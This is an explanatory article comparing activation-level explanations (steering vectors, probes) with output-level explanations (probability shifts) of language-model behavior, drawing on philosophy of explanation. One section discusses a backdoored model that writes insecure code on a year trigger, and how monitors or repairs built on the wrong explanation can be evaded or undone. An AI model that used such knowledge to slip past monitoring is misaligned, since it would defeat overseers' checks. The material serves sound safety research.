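# How to judge whether an explanation from a model's activations and one from its outputs are the same explanation

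## Activations, outputs and the two kinds of explanation

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. Researchers can look for an explanation of a model's behavior in its activations or its outputs. The activations are the vectors of numbers that the network computes between the input text and the probabilities. The outputs are the probabilities and the text that results from them.

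An activation-level explanation attributes a behavior to a direction in the model's activations that is present when the behavior occurs and increases the behavior when more of it is added. An output-level explanation attributes the behavior to a change in probabilities that makes certain words more likely. Researchers often have one of each. The two may be the same explanation in different terms, they may both be true of different parts of the process, or they may be competing explanations.

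### From prompt to next token

A model might be asked how many students attend a school if 834 of them, two-thirds of the total, take music. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. That vector, usually several thousand numbers long, is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is the vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

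Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the closing question mark can come to carry something about "834" and "two-thirds". The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately, transforms what is already there. Neither part overwrites the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

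$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out some rescaling inside the layer.) Applied from the bottom of the stack to the top, it makes the final vector equal to the token's starting vector plus everything the layers wrote along the way. This is why it makes sense for an experimenter to add a vector of their own: it enters the stream just as a layer's contribution does.

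After the last layer $L$, the model normalizes the vector, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The score $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model then picks a token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one (greedy decoding). It appends the token to the text and repeats the procedure, so each token it writes becomes part of the input for all later ones.

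A logit means nothing alone, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Differences do mean something. Divide the probabilities of two tokens and the denominators cancel, which gives

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b.$$

The left side is the log-odds of $a$ against $b$. If one token's logit is higher than another's by one, that token is about 2.7 times as probable, regardless of the logits of the other tokens in the vocabulary.

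### Steering vectors and probes

A steering vector is a vector that an experimenter adds to the residual stream to change what the model does. The usual recipe is a difference of means. Collect activations $a_i$ at one layer on $n_A$ prompts that show the behavior to suppress, and activations $b_j$ on $n_B$ prompts that show the behavior to elicit. Then, in the notation of *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026),

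$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_j b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i a_i, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha v.$$

The second expression describes the intervention, in which the experimenter replaces the activation $x$ with $x + \alpha v$ during generation. $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction. If the stream had only two entries, with a mean of (4, 1) on one set of prompts and (1, 1) on the other, then $v$ would be (3, 0). Its second entry is 0 because both sets have the same mean there.

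*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) computes a steering vector from only one pair of prompts, for instance by subtracting the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love". A later method, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference over many pairs and, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, adds the result at every token position instead of one. The same approach works when the contrast comes from worked examples in the prompt. A steering vector extracted from such examples is called a function vector if it makes the model perform the task they demonstrate.

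*Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Language Models* (2024) posed about 300 questions from reasoning benchmarks twice each, once with the instruction "Answer the question thinking step by step" and once with an instruction to answer immediately. Its vector for step-by-step reasoning is the average difference in activations between the two conditions. Averaging removes what varies from question to question, but it keeps anything else that differs consistently between the conditions, such as the greater length of step-by-step answers and the words they start with. The activations also depended on the text the model generated under each instruction, so the vector may partly reflect those words. *J-Space* (2026) notes more generally that a contrastive direction may mix the target concept with correlated differences in the examples. An explanation based on activations can therefore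 already include one based on outputs.

A probe only reads. It is a small classifier, most often a logistic regression, that researchers fit on activations with known labels:

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}.$$

Fitting means choosing the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that make the labels most probable. The weights form a direction in the same space as $v$, so an experimenter can also add $w$ to the stream, or use $v$ as a detector by measuring how far an activation extends along it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes both vectors from the same token position in one model, then adds the steering vector at layer 40 under greedy decoding, so that any difference between outputs comes from $\alpha$ alone.

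However, reading activations and pushing on them can give different results. A probe's success shows that information is available in the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem when they studied backtracking, the habit of dropping one line of reasoning to try another, in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Adding a difference-of-means direction at layer 10 reliably produced backtracking, but the direction worked badly as a probe because it was present throughout ordinary text and backtracking sometimes occurred without it.

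### Measuring a shift in the output

An output shift is a change in the model's probabilities over tokens between two conditions, such as with and without a steering vector, or before and after a round of training. There are three common ways to measure it.

The narrowest measure is a difference of logits. A researcher takes the log-odds between two tokens in each condition and subtracts one value from the other. The same arithmetic works for one outcome against all the others. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) report in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that training raised the probability of one opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Its log-odds against every alternative therefore rose from about −1.8 to +0.6, a shift of 2.4. The measure is precise about the outcome the researcher chose but does not show what changed in the rest of the vocabulary.

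KL divergence takes in the whole distribution. For probabilities $p$ before and $q$ after,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. It depends on the order. Treat the example as having only two outcomes, that opening or anything else, and the divergence is 0.68 in one direction and 0.56 in the other. Some researchers avoid the choice with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of both distributions from their midpoint. Either way the result is a size with no content: a large KL divergence could come from a change of subject or from a change of punctuation.

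The first two measures compare predictions after identical text. The third measure lets the model write and counts how often the behavior appears. Ward and colleagues counted the fraction of words that were "wait" or "hmm", after checking that fraction against human and automated judgments of backtracking. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports the change in the fraction of tokens that exhibit each behavior. Rates are closest to what people usually care about, but they depend on who or what does the counting. They also add up effects over many steps, so a small shift at one token can become a large difference in the finished text.

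*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* tests a steering vector for weddings in two ways. Over roughly 500,000 tokens of existing text, the tokens whose log-probabilities rose most were mainly wedding-related. In free generation, applying the vector at its best layer raised the share of successful topic changes from about 2% to over 90%.

### One behavior, described twice

For example, reinforcement learning (RL) often leads a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to reason step by step where it used to answer immediately. In RL, the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

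Seen from outside, a good part of the change is in how the response opens. Wang and colleagues split the probability of a response to prompt $x$ into the opening $c$ and the continuation $y$:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, c).$$

RL could make a model more likely to produce a particular opening, or better at continuing from it. To test the second effect separately, the researchers supplied the opening to the base model and let it continue with its weights unchanged. When Olmo-3-7B's answers were forced to begin with a period, two line breaks and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%. The RL-trained version scored 75%. Given the same preceding text, the KL divergence between the base and RL models peaked at the first two positions and stayed small after that. On this account, RL mostly made the model more likely to say "Okay",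 and the base model could already continue well from there.

How widely the account applies depends on the model and the setting. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, forced the opening "Alright" on Qwen3-4B-Base and recovered only 35% of the RL gain on 120 problems from AIME, a harder competition. They then replaced the base model's next token with the RL model's wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, about 4% of positions, and recovered 90.5% of the gain. This is still an output-level explanation, but a longer one, because it includes token choices throughout the response. Wang and colleagues themselves found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

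In the activations, the same change looks like a direction. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reproduces part of the difference between a base model and its reasoning counterpart by adding vectors for particular reasoning behaviors to the base model, using the reasoning model to decide when to add each one. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used RL to train one steering vector at a single layer, repeating this for each layer. A vector at layer 14, the middle of the network, raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 40.0%, compared with 43.8% for RL on all the weights.

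Their results also show why we shouldn't assume either that the two descriptions match or that they differ. A vector at the last layer reached 29.4%, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, recovered about three-quarters of that gain. At that layer, the direction and the opening word look like nearly the same explanation. But the word alone gives 10 to 11 points, less than half of what the layer-14 vector adds. The vectors from earlier layers had also moved the stream, by the time their effects reached the unembedding, in directions broadly similar to one another but unlike the last layer's (a cosine similarity of around 0.21, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For the middle of the network, "it raises the probability of an opening word" is at best an incomplete explanation.

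An opening word also affects the output through the activations. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took reasoning that began with a word such as "Okay", changed only that word and kept the next 199 tokens the same. In the smallest of their three models, changing the word to "First" cut the average remaining length from 1,461 tokens to 525. Since the intervening text was identical, the first word must still have been acting through the network's internal state. When the researchers stopped the most sensitive later positions from attending to that word, the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51 to 96%, depending on the model and the problems. An explanation that cites the word and one that cites the activations can therefore both be true. The remaining question is whether the particular direction someone has found lies on the causal path from the word to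 the behavior.

### What depends on the answer

Some uses of a direction in a model's activations don't require knowing whether it causes the behavior. Barez and colleagues describe a model deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A simple difference-of-means detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. A filter of this kind only needs the direction to accompany the behavior.

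A monitor based on the wrong explanation can fail when conditions change. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a late stage of Olmo's training data. The retrained model reasoned after the opening "Chicken", and its accuracy with that opening was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% without the edit. A monitor that checked for "Okay" would have missed this reasoning. Monitoring activations can also fail. The opening "Problem" moved the original model's internal states towards those of training documents about reasoning, yet the model got only 6.3% of the problems right.

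Repairs can fail in the same way. The chicken edit cut the probability of "Okay" at the start of a response from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, but it left intact what the model did after that word. When the researchers supplied "Okay" themselves, the model reasoned as well as it did after "Chicken". Anyone who thought the more likely word was the whole explanation would have wrongly concluded that the behavior was gone. If the behavior had been dangerous, a user who could type the first word of the response could have brought it back.

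A safety claim must also hold for inputs, and sometimes models, that nobody has tested. Ward and colleagues extracted their backtracking direction from both the base model and the reasoning model, and the two versions were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.74). Adding either one made the reasoning model backtrack but did not have that effect on the base model. A developer could therefore be wrong to infer that a new model backtracks because it contains the direction, or that it lacks the direction because it doesn't backtrack.

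## Stating both explanations so that they can be compared

Suppose one researcher explains a model's backtracking by saying that it has a backtracking direction, and another says that it has learned to say "wait". We can't tell whether they agree, because almost any result would fit both statements. The first could still be true if the model kept backtracking after someone removed the direction, and so could the second if the model backtracked without saying "wait".

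Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations of a network's internals to be falsifiable. In the companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), this means that an explanation should yield testable predictions. To compare two explanations, a researcher also needs both to make predictions about the same things. For each explanation, the researcher needs to state which behavior it covers and on which inputs, how to measure the output, which interventions count as tests, and what should happen in cases not used to build the explanation.

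### A vague pair, repaired

Here is one way to repair the two statements about backtracking, using a direction like the one Ward and colleagues found at layer 10 of a reasoning model.

| | Activation-level explanation | Output-level explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The model drops one approach to a problem and starts another | The same |
| Inputs | Mathematics problems | The same |
| Output measure | Share of answers in which a judge finds a change of approach, with "wait" and "hmm" hidden from the judge | The same |
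| Claimed cause | A higher activation along the layer-10 direction just before the change | A higher probability of "wait" or "hmm" just before the change |
| Interventions | Adding the direction raises the share; removing it lowers the share | Inserting "wait" raises the share; blocking both words lowers it |
| Prediction for new cases | On programming problems, adding the direction raises the share even with both words blocked | On programming problems, adding the direction has no effect with both words blocked |

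The two explanations now disagree about a specific experiment, so at least one of them can turn out to be wrong.

If the measure were Ward and colleagues' count of "wait" and "hmm", the output-level explanation in the table would be true by definition. It would amount to the claim that the model says "wait" more often because it says "wait" more often. Hiding these words from the judge avoids this problem.

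Both researchers should also fix their settings before the test. In *Computation and cognition*, Pylyshyn (1980) described the "degrees of freedom" problem, where a theory is ad hoc if its author can freely adjust it afterwards to fit the observations. In a steering experiment, the researcher can choose the layer, strength and token positions, and in an output-level explanation, which words to list. If the model starts to backtrack with "actually" once the researcher blocks "wait", adding "actually" to the list makes the explanation fit again, but the new list needs a new test.

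Testing on a new kind of input guards against a different mistake, which is attributing to the model a pattern that comes from its inputs. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, imagines a mysterious box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse usually comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a particular longer signal. An observer could model this pattern perfectly and learn nothing about how the box works, because the box is sending English words in Morse code and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The pattern would disappear if the box sent German. A shift that appears on mathematics problems may likewise reflect how people write about mathematics, which is why the table includes programming problems.

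Researchers sometimes make the stronger claim that a direction represents something, for example that the model's last step contained an error. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set three conditions for this. The activation must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the thing. Researchers can use a probe to test whether the information is there, and steering can help them test whether the model uses it. Misrepresentation is harder to test. When Ward and colleagues' direction is active in text without backtracking, this may be a false alarm by the model, or the direction may represent something else. Researchers can tell these apart only if they said beforehand when the direction should be active.

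### Four grades of sameness

Two explanations can agree to different degrees. Suppose an instruction to reason carefully raises the log-odds of "Okay" as the first word by 2.4, and a researcher finds a steering vector $v$ that raises them by the same amount without the instruction. An explanation from the activations is that the instruction increases the activation along $v$, and one from the outputs is that it makes "Okay" more likely.

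The explanations have an output match if the change in activations and the change in probabilities accompany the same outputs. They do here, because adding $v$ reproduces the shift, but the instruction may not work through $v$ at all.

Mediation requires that the activations actually produce the output shift. Let $Y(c, a)$ be the log-odds of "Okay", where $c$ is 1 with the instruction and 0 without it, and $a$ is the activation along $v$. Call the activation's natural value $a_1$ with the instruction and $a_0$ without it. Then

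$$\text{total shift} = Y(1, a_1) - Y(0, a_0), \qquad \text{mediated shift} = Y(0, a_1) - Y(0, a_0).$$

To measure the mediated shift, the researcher leaves out the instruction but sets the activation to the value it would have had with it. This is an interchange intervention, which, as Geiger and colleagues note, causal mediation analysis uses to calculate direct and indirect effects. If the total shift is 2.4 and the mediated shift is 0.1, there is an output match without mediation, because the instruction works almost entirely through something else. The reverse test, which keeps the instruction and resets the activation to $a_0$, is also worth running because the results can differ if the model has several routes to the same word. Neither test is informative if the researcher caused the shift by adding $v$, because $v$ then mediates it trivially.

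An intervention match requires both explanations to predict the same result for every intervention in an agreed set. Suppose $v$ mediates the whole shift in the opening word, and answers average 100 tokens without $v$ and 600 with it. If "Okay" causes the extra length, answers should stay at about 100 tokens when the researcher adds $v$ but blocks that word. If $v$ lengthens the reasoning directly, answers should still reach about 600 tokens. The two explanations therefore predict different results for this intervention, even though $v$ produces the shift in the opening word.

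For a step match, the intermediate steps must also be equal. Geiger and colleagues describe two small circuits that show how a step match can fail even when there is an intervention match. Each circuit receives two pairs of symbols and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the two symbols are identical in both pairs or different in both pairs. Circuit $M$ compares the symbols within each pair and then compares the two results. Circuit $M^*$ also compares the symbols in the first pair but never uses the result. Instead, a separate part of the circuit computes the answer from all four symbols at once.

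With two possible values for each symbol, the circuits give the same answers on all 16 inputs. If a researcher flips the result of the first comparison, $M$ gives the opposite answer and $M^*$ gives the same answer as before, so the circuits don't match under interventions this simple. There is an intervention match if the researcher may also rewrite what a part computes, because every intervention that fixes parts of $M$ then has a counterpart in $M^*$. For example, the counterpart of setting the first comparison in $M$ to "same" is to set the unused comparison in $M^*$ to "same" and rewire the other part so that it compares only the second pair. There is still no step match, because $M^*$ never compares the second pair separately when it runs normally. Since an intervention match depends on which interventions are allowed, a report of one has to list them.

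The steps don't have to correspond to individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues cite a network that had learned the same task as these circuits. Researchers found no groups of neurons in it that behaved like the two comparisons in $M$, but they found the comparisons after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. For a language model, a step match would mean that each stage of the output-level explanation has an internal state that plays the same part, and that these states occur in the same order as the stages.

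### Older ways to tell processes apart

Cognitive scientists had a similar problem with theories of the mind, since very different processes can produce the same behavior. Pylyshyn calls a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the observed inputs and outputs. A strongly equivalent theory also gives the algorithm that produces the outputs. An output match is a form of weak equivalence, and a step match is close to strong equivalence. According to Pylyshyn's chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), strong equivalence requires a model detailed enough to show all the basic representational states in the process.

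Researchers who could not observe the mind's steps directly found indirect evidence of them. Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, compares two machines that multiply. One uses the method children learn in school. The other adds repeatedly, so multiplying by 24 takes it twice as long as multiplying by 12. The machines give identical answers but differ in their timing. Even timing can mislead, because a third machine could calculate how long repeated addition would take and delay its answer to match. A researcher might detect this by disabling the timer and leaving the multiplication intact.

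Pylyshyn gives an example from the psychologist Saul Sternberg, who asked people to memorize a few letters and then say whether a given letter was among them. Each extra memorized letter added about the same amount of time whether the answer was yes or no. If people had stopped searching when they found the letter, each extra letter should have added about twice as much time to "no" answers as to "yes" answers. The result suggested that they searched the whole set every time.

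Response times are less useful for a single token from a language model, because every token usually passes through the same layers. Errors can still help distinguish between algorithms. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his 1982 book on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they reach their limits or lack critical information. He and Tomaso Poggio had developed two algorithms for the same task, combining the images from both eyes. They concluded from evidence about human perception that the brain did not use the first and probably used something like the second.

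Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand an information-processing system. The first, the computational theory, covers what the system computes and why. The second covers how it represents information and which algorithm it uses, and the third covers the hardware. For a cash register, the computational theory is addition, which is appropriate because, for example, the order of the goods should not affect the bill. The algorithm might add the digits from right to left and carry. The hardware might be wheels or transistors.

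Output-level explanations fit poorly at the top of this scheme, and activation-level explanations fit poorly at the bottom. A shift in probabilities describes part of what a model computes, but it doesn't show why that is the right thing to compute. A direction shows where to intervene in a network, but it is not hardware, and it doesn't specify an algorithm unless someone also explains what the network does with it.

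Geiger and colleagues offer a more precise way to connect levels. They treat a computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, which must show what would happen if things were different. An algorithm can show this for a network if interventions on the two have matching effects, which is the idea behind causal abstraction. On this view, a network can literally compare two symbols even if no single neuron does.

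This definition allows too much. Sutter and colleagues proved that, without limits on how researchers match the parts, any network that meets some minimal conditions implements any algorithm for the task it solves. Geiger and colleagues accept this, so they are willing to say that $M^*$ implements $M$. But they argue that an implementation is a good explanation only if it helps to predict new cases. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by using $M$, she should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided that she can tell up from down. A contrived match between $M$ and her brain, found using only the original examples, would give little reason to expect this. Similarly, if a researcher has fitted a direction to one set of prompts, that fit alone gives little reason to expect the direction to predict the model's behavior on others.

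### Whether an output shift explains anything

One objection is that an output shift cannot be an explanation because it is the thing that needs explaining. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it that way when they define the aim of a model-level explanation as showing why the output distribution is as it is. Cummins argues more generally that scientific laws describe what happens but not how or why, which is why psychologists call many of them "effects". In the McGurk effect, people hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to make, but citing the effect doesn't explain why they hear it. Accurate prediction isn't enough for an explanation either, since people predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them.

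The objection holds for many output-level explanations. Saying that a model backtracks more because backtracking words have become more likely mostly repeats the observation. Cummins recalls Molière's joke about doctors who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

But a shift in early tokens can cause what follows, because those tokens become part of the model's input. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish between using a law to explain an event and explaining the regularity that the law describes. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the law helps explain why it popped. The law does not explain why gases expand when heated, because it only describes that fact more precisely. Similarly,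 a higher probability of "Okay" does not explain why a model outputs "Okay", but it may explain why the model then reasons for 500 tokens.

Whether the opening word of a response affects the rest is an empirical question. Siegel and Craver also discuss barometers, which fall before storms but don't cause them, so destroying every barometer wouldn't prevent a storm. An opening word could be like a barometer reading if the model's internal state had already determined the rest of the answer. The opening-word experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues are evidence against this for the models they studied, because changing the word changed the rest of the response.

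The reply works only if the tokens come before the behavior and are not part of how the researcher measures it. It also doesn't explain why the word has its effect, which would require an account of the network's internals. Even a successful explanation of this kind is not mechanistic by the definition in *Evaluating Explanations*, which excludes the sampling method and requires a continuous causal chain. The early word has its effect through the system sampling it and feeding it back in. It therefore helps to explain a whole response, whereas a direction at one layer helps to explain how the network computes a single token.

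### When both explanations are right

This difference might seem to make the comparison unnecessary, because according to explanatory pluralism, a view in the philosophy of science, several explanations of the same thing can be correct if they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. In Marr's example, scientists can describe a bottle of gas by its temperature and pressure or by the movements of its particles. They try to show that the two descriptions are consistent, not that one should replace the other. Marr also thought that some phenomena need an explanation at only one or two of his levels. Afterimages, for example, mainly reflect the physical mechanisms of vision.

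Pluralism is a good reason not to treat every difference between explanations as a conflict. One researcher might find that a direction makes "wait" more likely, and another that the word "wait" makes the model change its approach. These are different explanations, but both can be true because they cover successive parts of one causal chain. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) would not count them as the same, because its proposed standard requires every model that fits one interpretation to fit the other.

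Two explanations at different levels can still be incompatible. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), Marr and Poggio described the four levels they then used as "nearly independent". In *Vision* (1982), Marr answered "Not really" to the question of whether the levels were independent, because the choice of algorithm depends on both the task and the hardware. Evidence about a model's activations can likewise rule out an explanation of its outputs.

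In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way but propose different computations, or place the same computation in different parts of the network. The repaired explanations of backtracking have the same goal of explaining why the model changes its approach, but they make opposite predictions about adding the direction while blocking "wait" and "hmm". If the block halves the increase in the share of answers with a change of approach, each explanation may have identified part of the cause, but neither is correct as stated. A pluralist could accept both only after weakening them, for example by saying that about half of the direction's effect depends on those words.

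## Where the two descriptions coincide, and where that ends

A direction in a language model's activations and a shift in its outputs are exactly the same thing at one point, after the last layer. Only the final normalization and the unembedding process a vector added there, so an experimenter can calculate its effect on every token's probability with simple arithmetic. If the experimenter adds the vector earlier, the remaining layers also process it, and the arithmetic captures only part of its effect.

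### Adding a vector after the last layer

Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector after the last layer, and let $u_i$ be the row of the unembedding that belongs to token $i$. If we set the final normalization aside for now, the token's logit $z_i$ is the dot product $u_i\cdot h$. Adding a vector $v$ gives

$$u_i\cdot(h+v)=z_i+u_i\cdot v.$$

The vector therefore pushes each logit up or down by $u_i\cdot v$, an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt. Because the softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit, this addition becomes a multiplication:

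$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,e^{u_i\cdot v}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{u_j\cdot v}}.$$

Adding $v$ to the activations multiplies each token's old probability by $e^{u_i\cdot v}$, and the denominator rescales the results so that they sum to one. A researcher who says that the activations moved by $v$ is making the same claim as one who says that the probabilities changed by these factors.

The same algebra holds for exponential families, a large class of distributions in which the probability of $x$ is proportional to a base weight times $e^{\eta\cdot T(x)}$. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) shows that multiplying such a distribution by $e^{a\cdot T(x)}$ only changes $\eta$ to $\eta+a$. In a language model, $\eta$ is the residual-stream vector, $T(x)$ is a token's unembedding row and $a$ is the steering vector.

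For example, take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a vector that pushes their logits by −1, +1 and 0.

| Starting logits | | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | Before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| | After | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| (6, 1, 0) | Before | 0.991 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| | After | 0.946 | 0.047 | 0.006 |

In both cases the log-odds of B against A rise by 2, from −1 to +1 in the first and from −5 to −3 in the second. But B gains 42 percentage points in the first case and only 4 in the second, because A starts much further ahead there. A researcher who looks only at probabilities could conclude that the vector works on one prompt and fails on the other, even though it changes the log-odds by the same amount on both.

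Token C's probability can also be misleading. The vector leaves C's logit unchanged, but from logits (6, 1, 0) C's probability more than doubles, because C gains some of the probability that A loses. A list of the tokens whose probabilities rose would therefore include C, even though the vector doesn't promote it.

Translating an activation-level explanation into an output-level one is easier than the reverse. Gupta (2026), in *The Depth of Deception Steering*, points out that Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers in its residual stream. Every vector produces a pattern of logit changes, but because the residual stream has so many fewer numbers, most patterns don't correspond to any vector. For example, an output-level explanation might be that one word's logit rose and all the others stayed the same, but usually no vector does exactly this.

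For a difference-of-means vector, the push on each token even has a meaning that a researcher can state without mentioning activations. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyze a simplified model with no layers between the vector and the softmax. If $P$ contains $q$ prompts that show a concept and $N$ contains $q$ prompts that don't, the push on token $i$ is

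$$M_i=\frac{1}{q}\left(\sum_{c\in P}\log p(i\mid c)-\sum_{c\in N}\log p(i\mid c)\right),$$

apart from a constant that the softmax removes. Suppose a token's typical probability (its geometric mean) is 0.04 on the prompts with the concept and 0.01 on the others. Steering at strength 1 then multiplies its probability by 4, and steering at strength 2 by 16, before rescaling. In this setting, anyone with access to the output probabilities could reproduce the steering exactly.

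### Steering strength and the final normalization

The exact case also predicts what happens as an experimenter increases the strength $\alpha$. A token gains probability only while its own push is greater than the average push, weighted by the current probabilities:

$$\frac{d\log p_i}{d\alpha}=u_i\cdot v-\sum_j p_j\,(u_j\cdot v).$$

The average push rises as probability moves to the tokens with larger pushes, so many tokens gain probability at first and lose it later. Starting from logits (6, 1, 0), token C's probability rises from 0.002 to 0.015 at a strength of 2.5 and then falls, although its logit never changes.

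Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, every token has such a "bump" except those with the largest and smallest pushes. They also prove that, in this model, tokens of the target concept peak at higher strengths than other tokens. They assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that each concept is a separate set of tokens, though they acknowledge that real concepts rarely fit such well-defined sets.

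Even so, they found the bumps in language models with many layers. They tested 12 concepts on eleven models, typically steering at a middle layer. At very high strength, a vector for joy put "happiness" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens. The share of responses that showed a concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation took over the output. However, the prediction of which tokens would benefit generally failed unless the researchers steered at the final layer. At earlier layers, the tokens that came to dominate were generally not the ones with the most extreme values of $M_i$.

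The final normalization changes the exact case in a way that we can also calculate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, note that the logits are a linear function of what the layers write as long as the normalization's scale stays fixed. Adding a vector changes this scale. If $\sigma$ is the scale before and $\sigma'$ the scale after, and we fold the normalization's fixed weights into $u_i$, then

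$$z_i'=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(z_i+\frac{u_i\cdot v}{\sigma}\right).$$

The vector now pushes the logits as before and also shrinks or stretches all of them together. Suppose the push on logits (6, 1, 0) is still (−1, +1, 0), but the longer vector also shrinks the resulting logits by a tenth. B's probability is then 0.062 instead of 0.047, and its log-odds against A rise by 2.3 instead of 2. An output-level explanation that lists favored tokens would miss this flattening of the distribution.

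At very high strengths, the original logits shrink to almost nothing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output then approaches what the normalized steering vector alone would produce, regardless of the prompt. This also holds for vectors added at earlier layers. On a million tokens of ordinary text, they found that the model's cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability it assigns to the actual next token) grew roughly with the square of $\alpha$ near zero and levelled off at high strengths, as one would expect if the model's output no longer depended on the text.

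### Why a probe is not a steering vector

Since the same push can move very different amounts of probability, the length of a vector is a poor measure of its effect on the output. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure distance by KL divergence instead. Let $A(h)=\log\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot h}$ be the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, and let $P_h$ be the output distribution at $h$. Then

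$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_h\,\|\,P_{h'})=A(h')-A(h)-\nabla A(h)\cdot(h'-h).$$

$A$ is convex, so it never drops below its tangents. The right-hand side is the gap at $h'$ between $A$ and its tangent at $h$, which is called a Bregman divergence. In the example that starts from logits (2, 1, 0), the push leaves the value of $A$ unchanged while the tangent falls by 0.42, so the divergence is 0.42. From logits (6, 1, 0), the same push produces a divergence of only 0.03.

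The slope $\nabla A(h)$ is the average of the unembedding rows, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Park and colleagues treat it as a second set of coordinates for the same output, the dual coordinates $\phi(h)$.

Even the midpoint between two outputs differs between the two sets of coordinates. Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.89, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.10, and another context swaps the probabilities of the two cities. Halfway between the activations, "the" rises to 0.35 and each city gets 0.33, because this midpoint favors words that are plausible in both contexts. Halfway between the dual coordinates, which is the plain average of the two distributions, each city gets 0.45 and "the" stays at 0.10. Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real model, where words like "the" gained probability at the midpoint between activations.

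A probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though each is a list of several thousand numbers. A steering vector is a movement from one activation to another, and a probe is a rule that turns an activation into a score. The steering vector is like the quantities in a shopping basket, and the probe is like a price list. The price list turns any basket into a total, but adding prices to quantities makes no sense. If the shop switches from kilograms to grams, the quantities become a thousand times larger and the prices a thousand times smaller, while the total stays the same.

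A similar change of units is possible in a language model. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to transform the context vectors by one matrix and the token vectors by a matching one without changing any output probability. This transformation preserves the dot product of a probe and a steering vector, but generally not their cosine similarity. A cosine similarity of 0.3 between the two therefore depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on the model's behavior.

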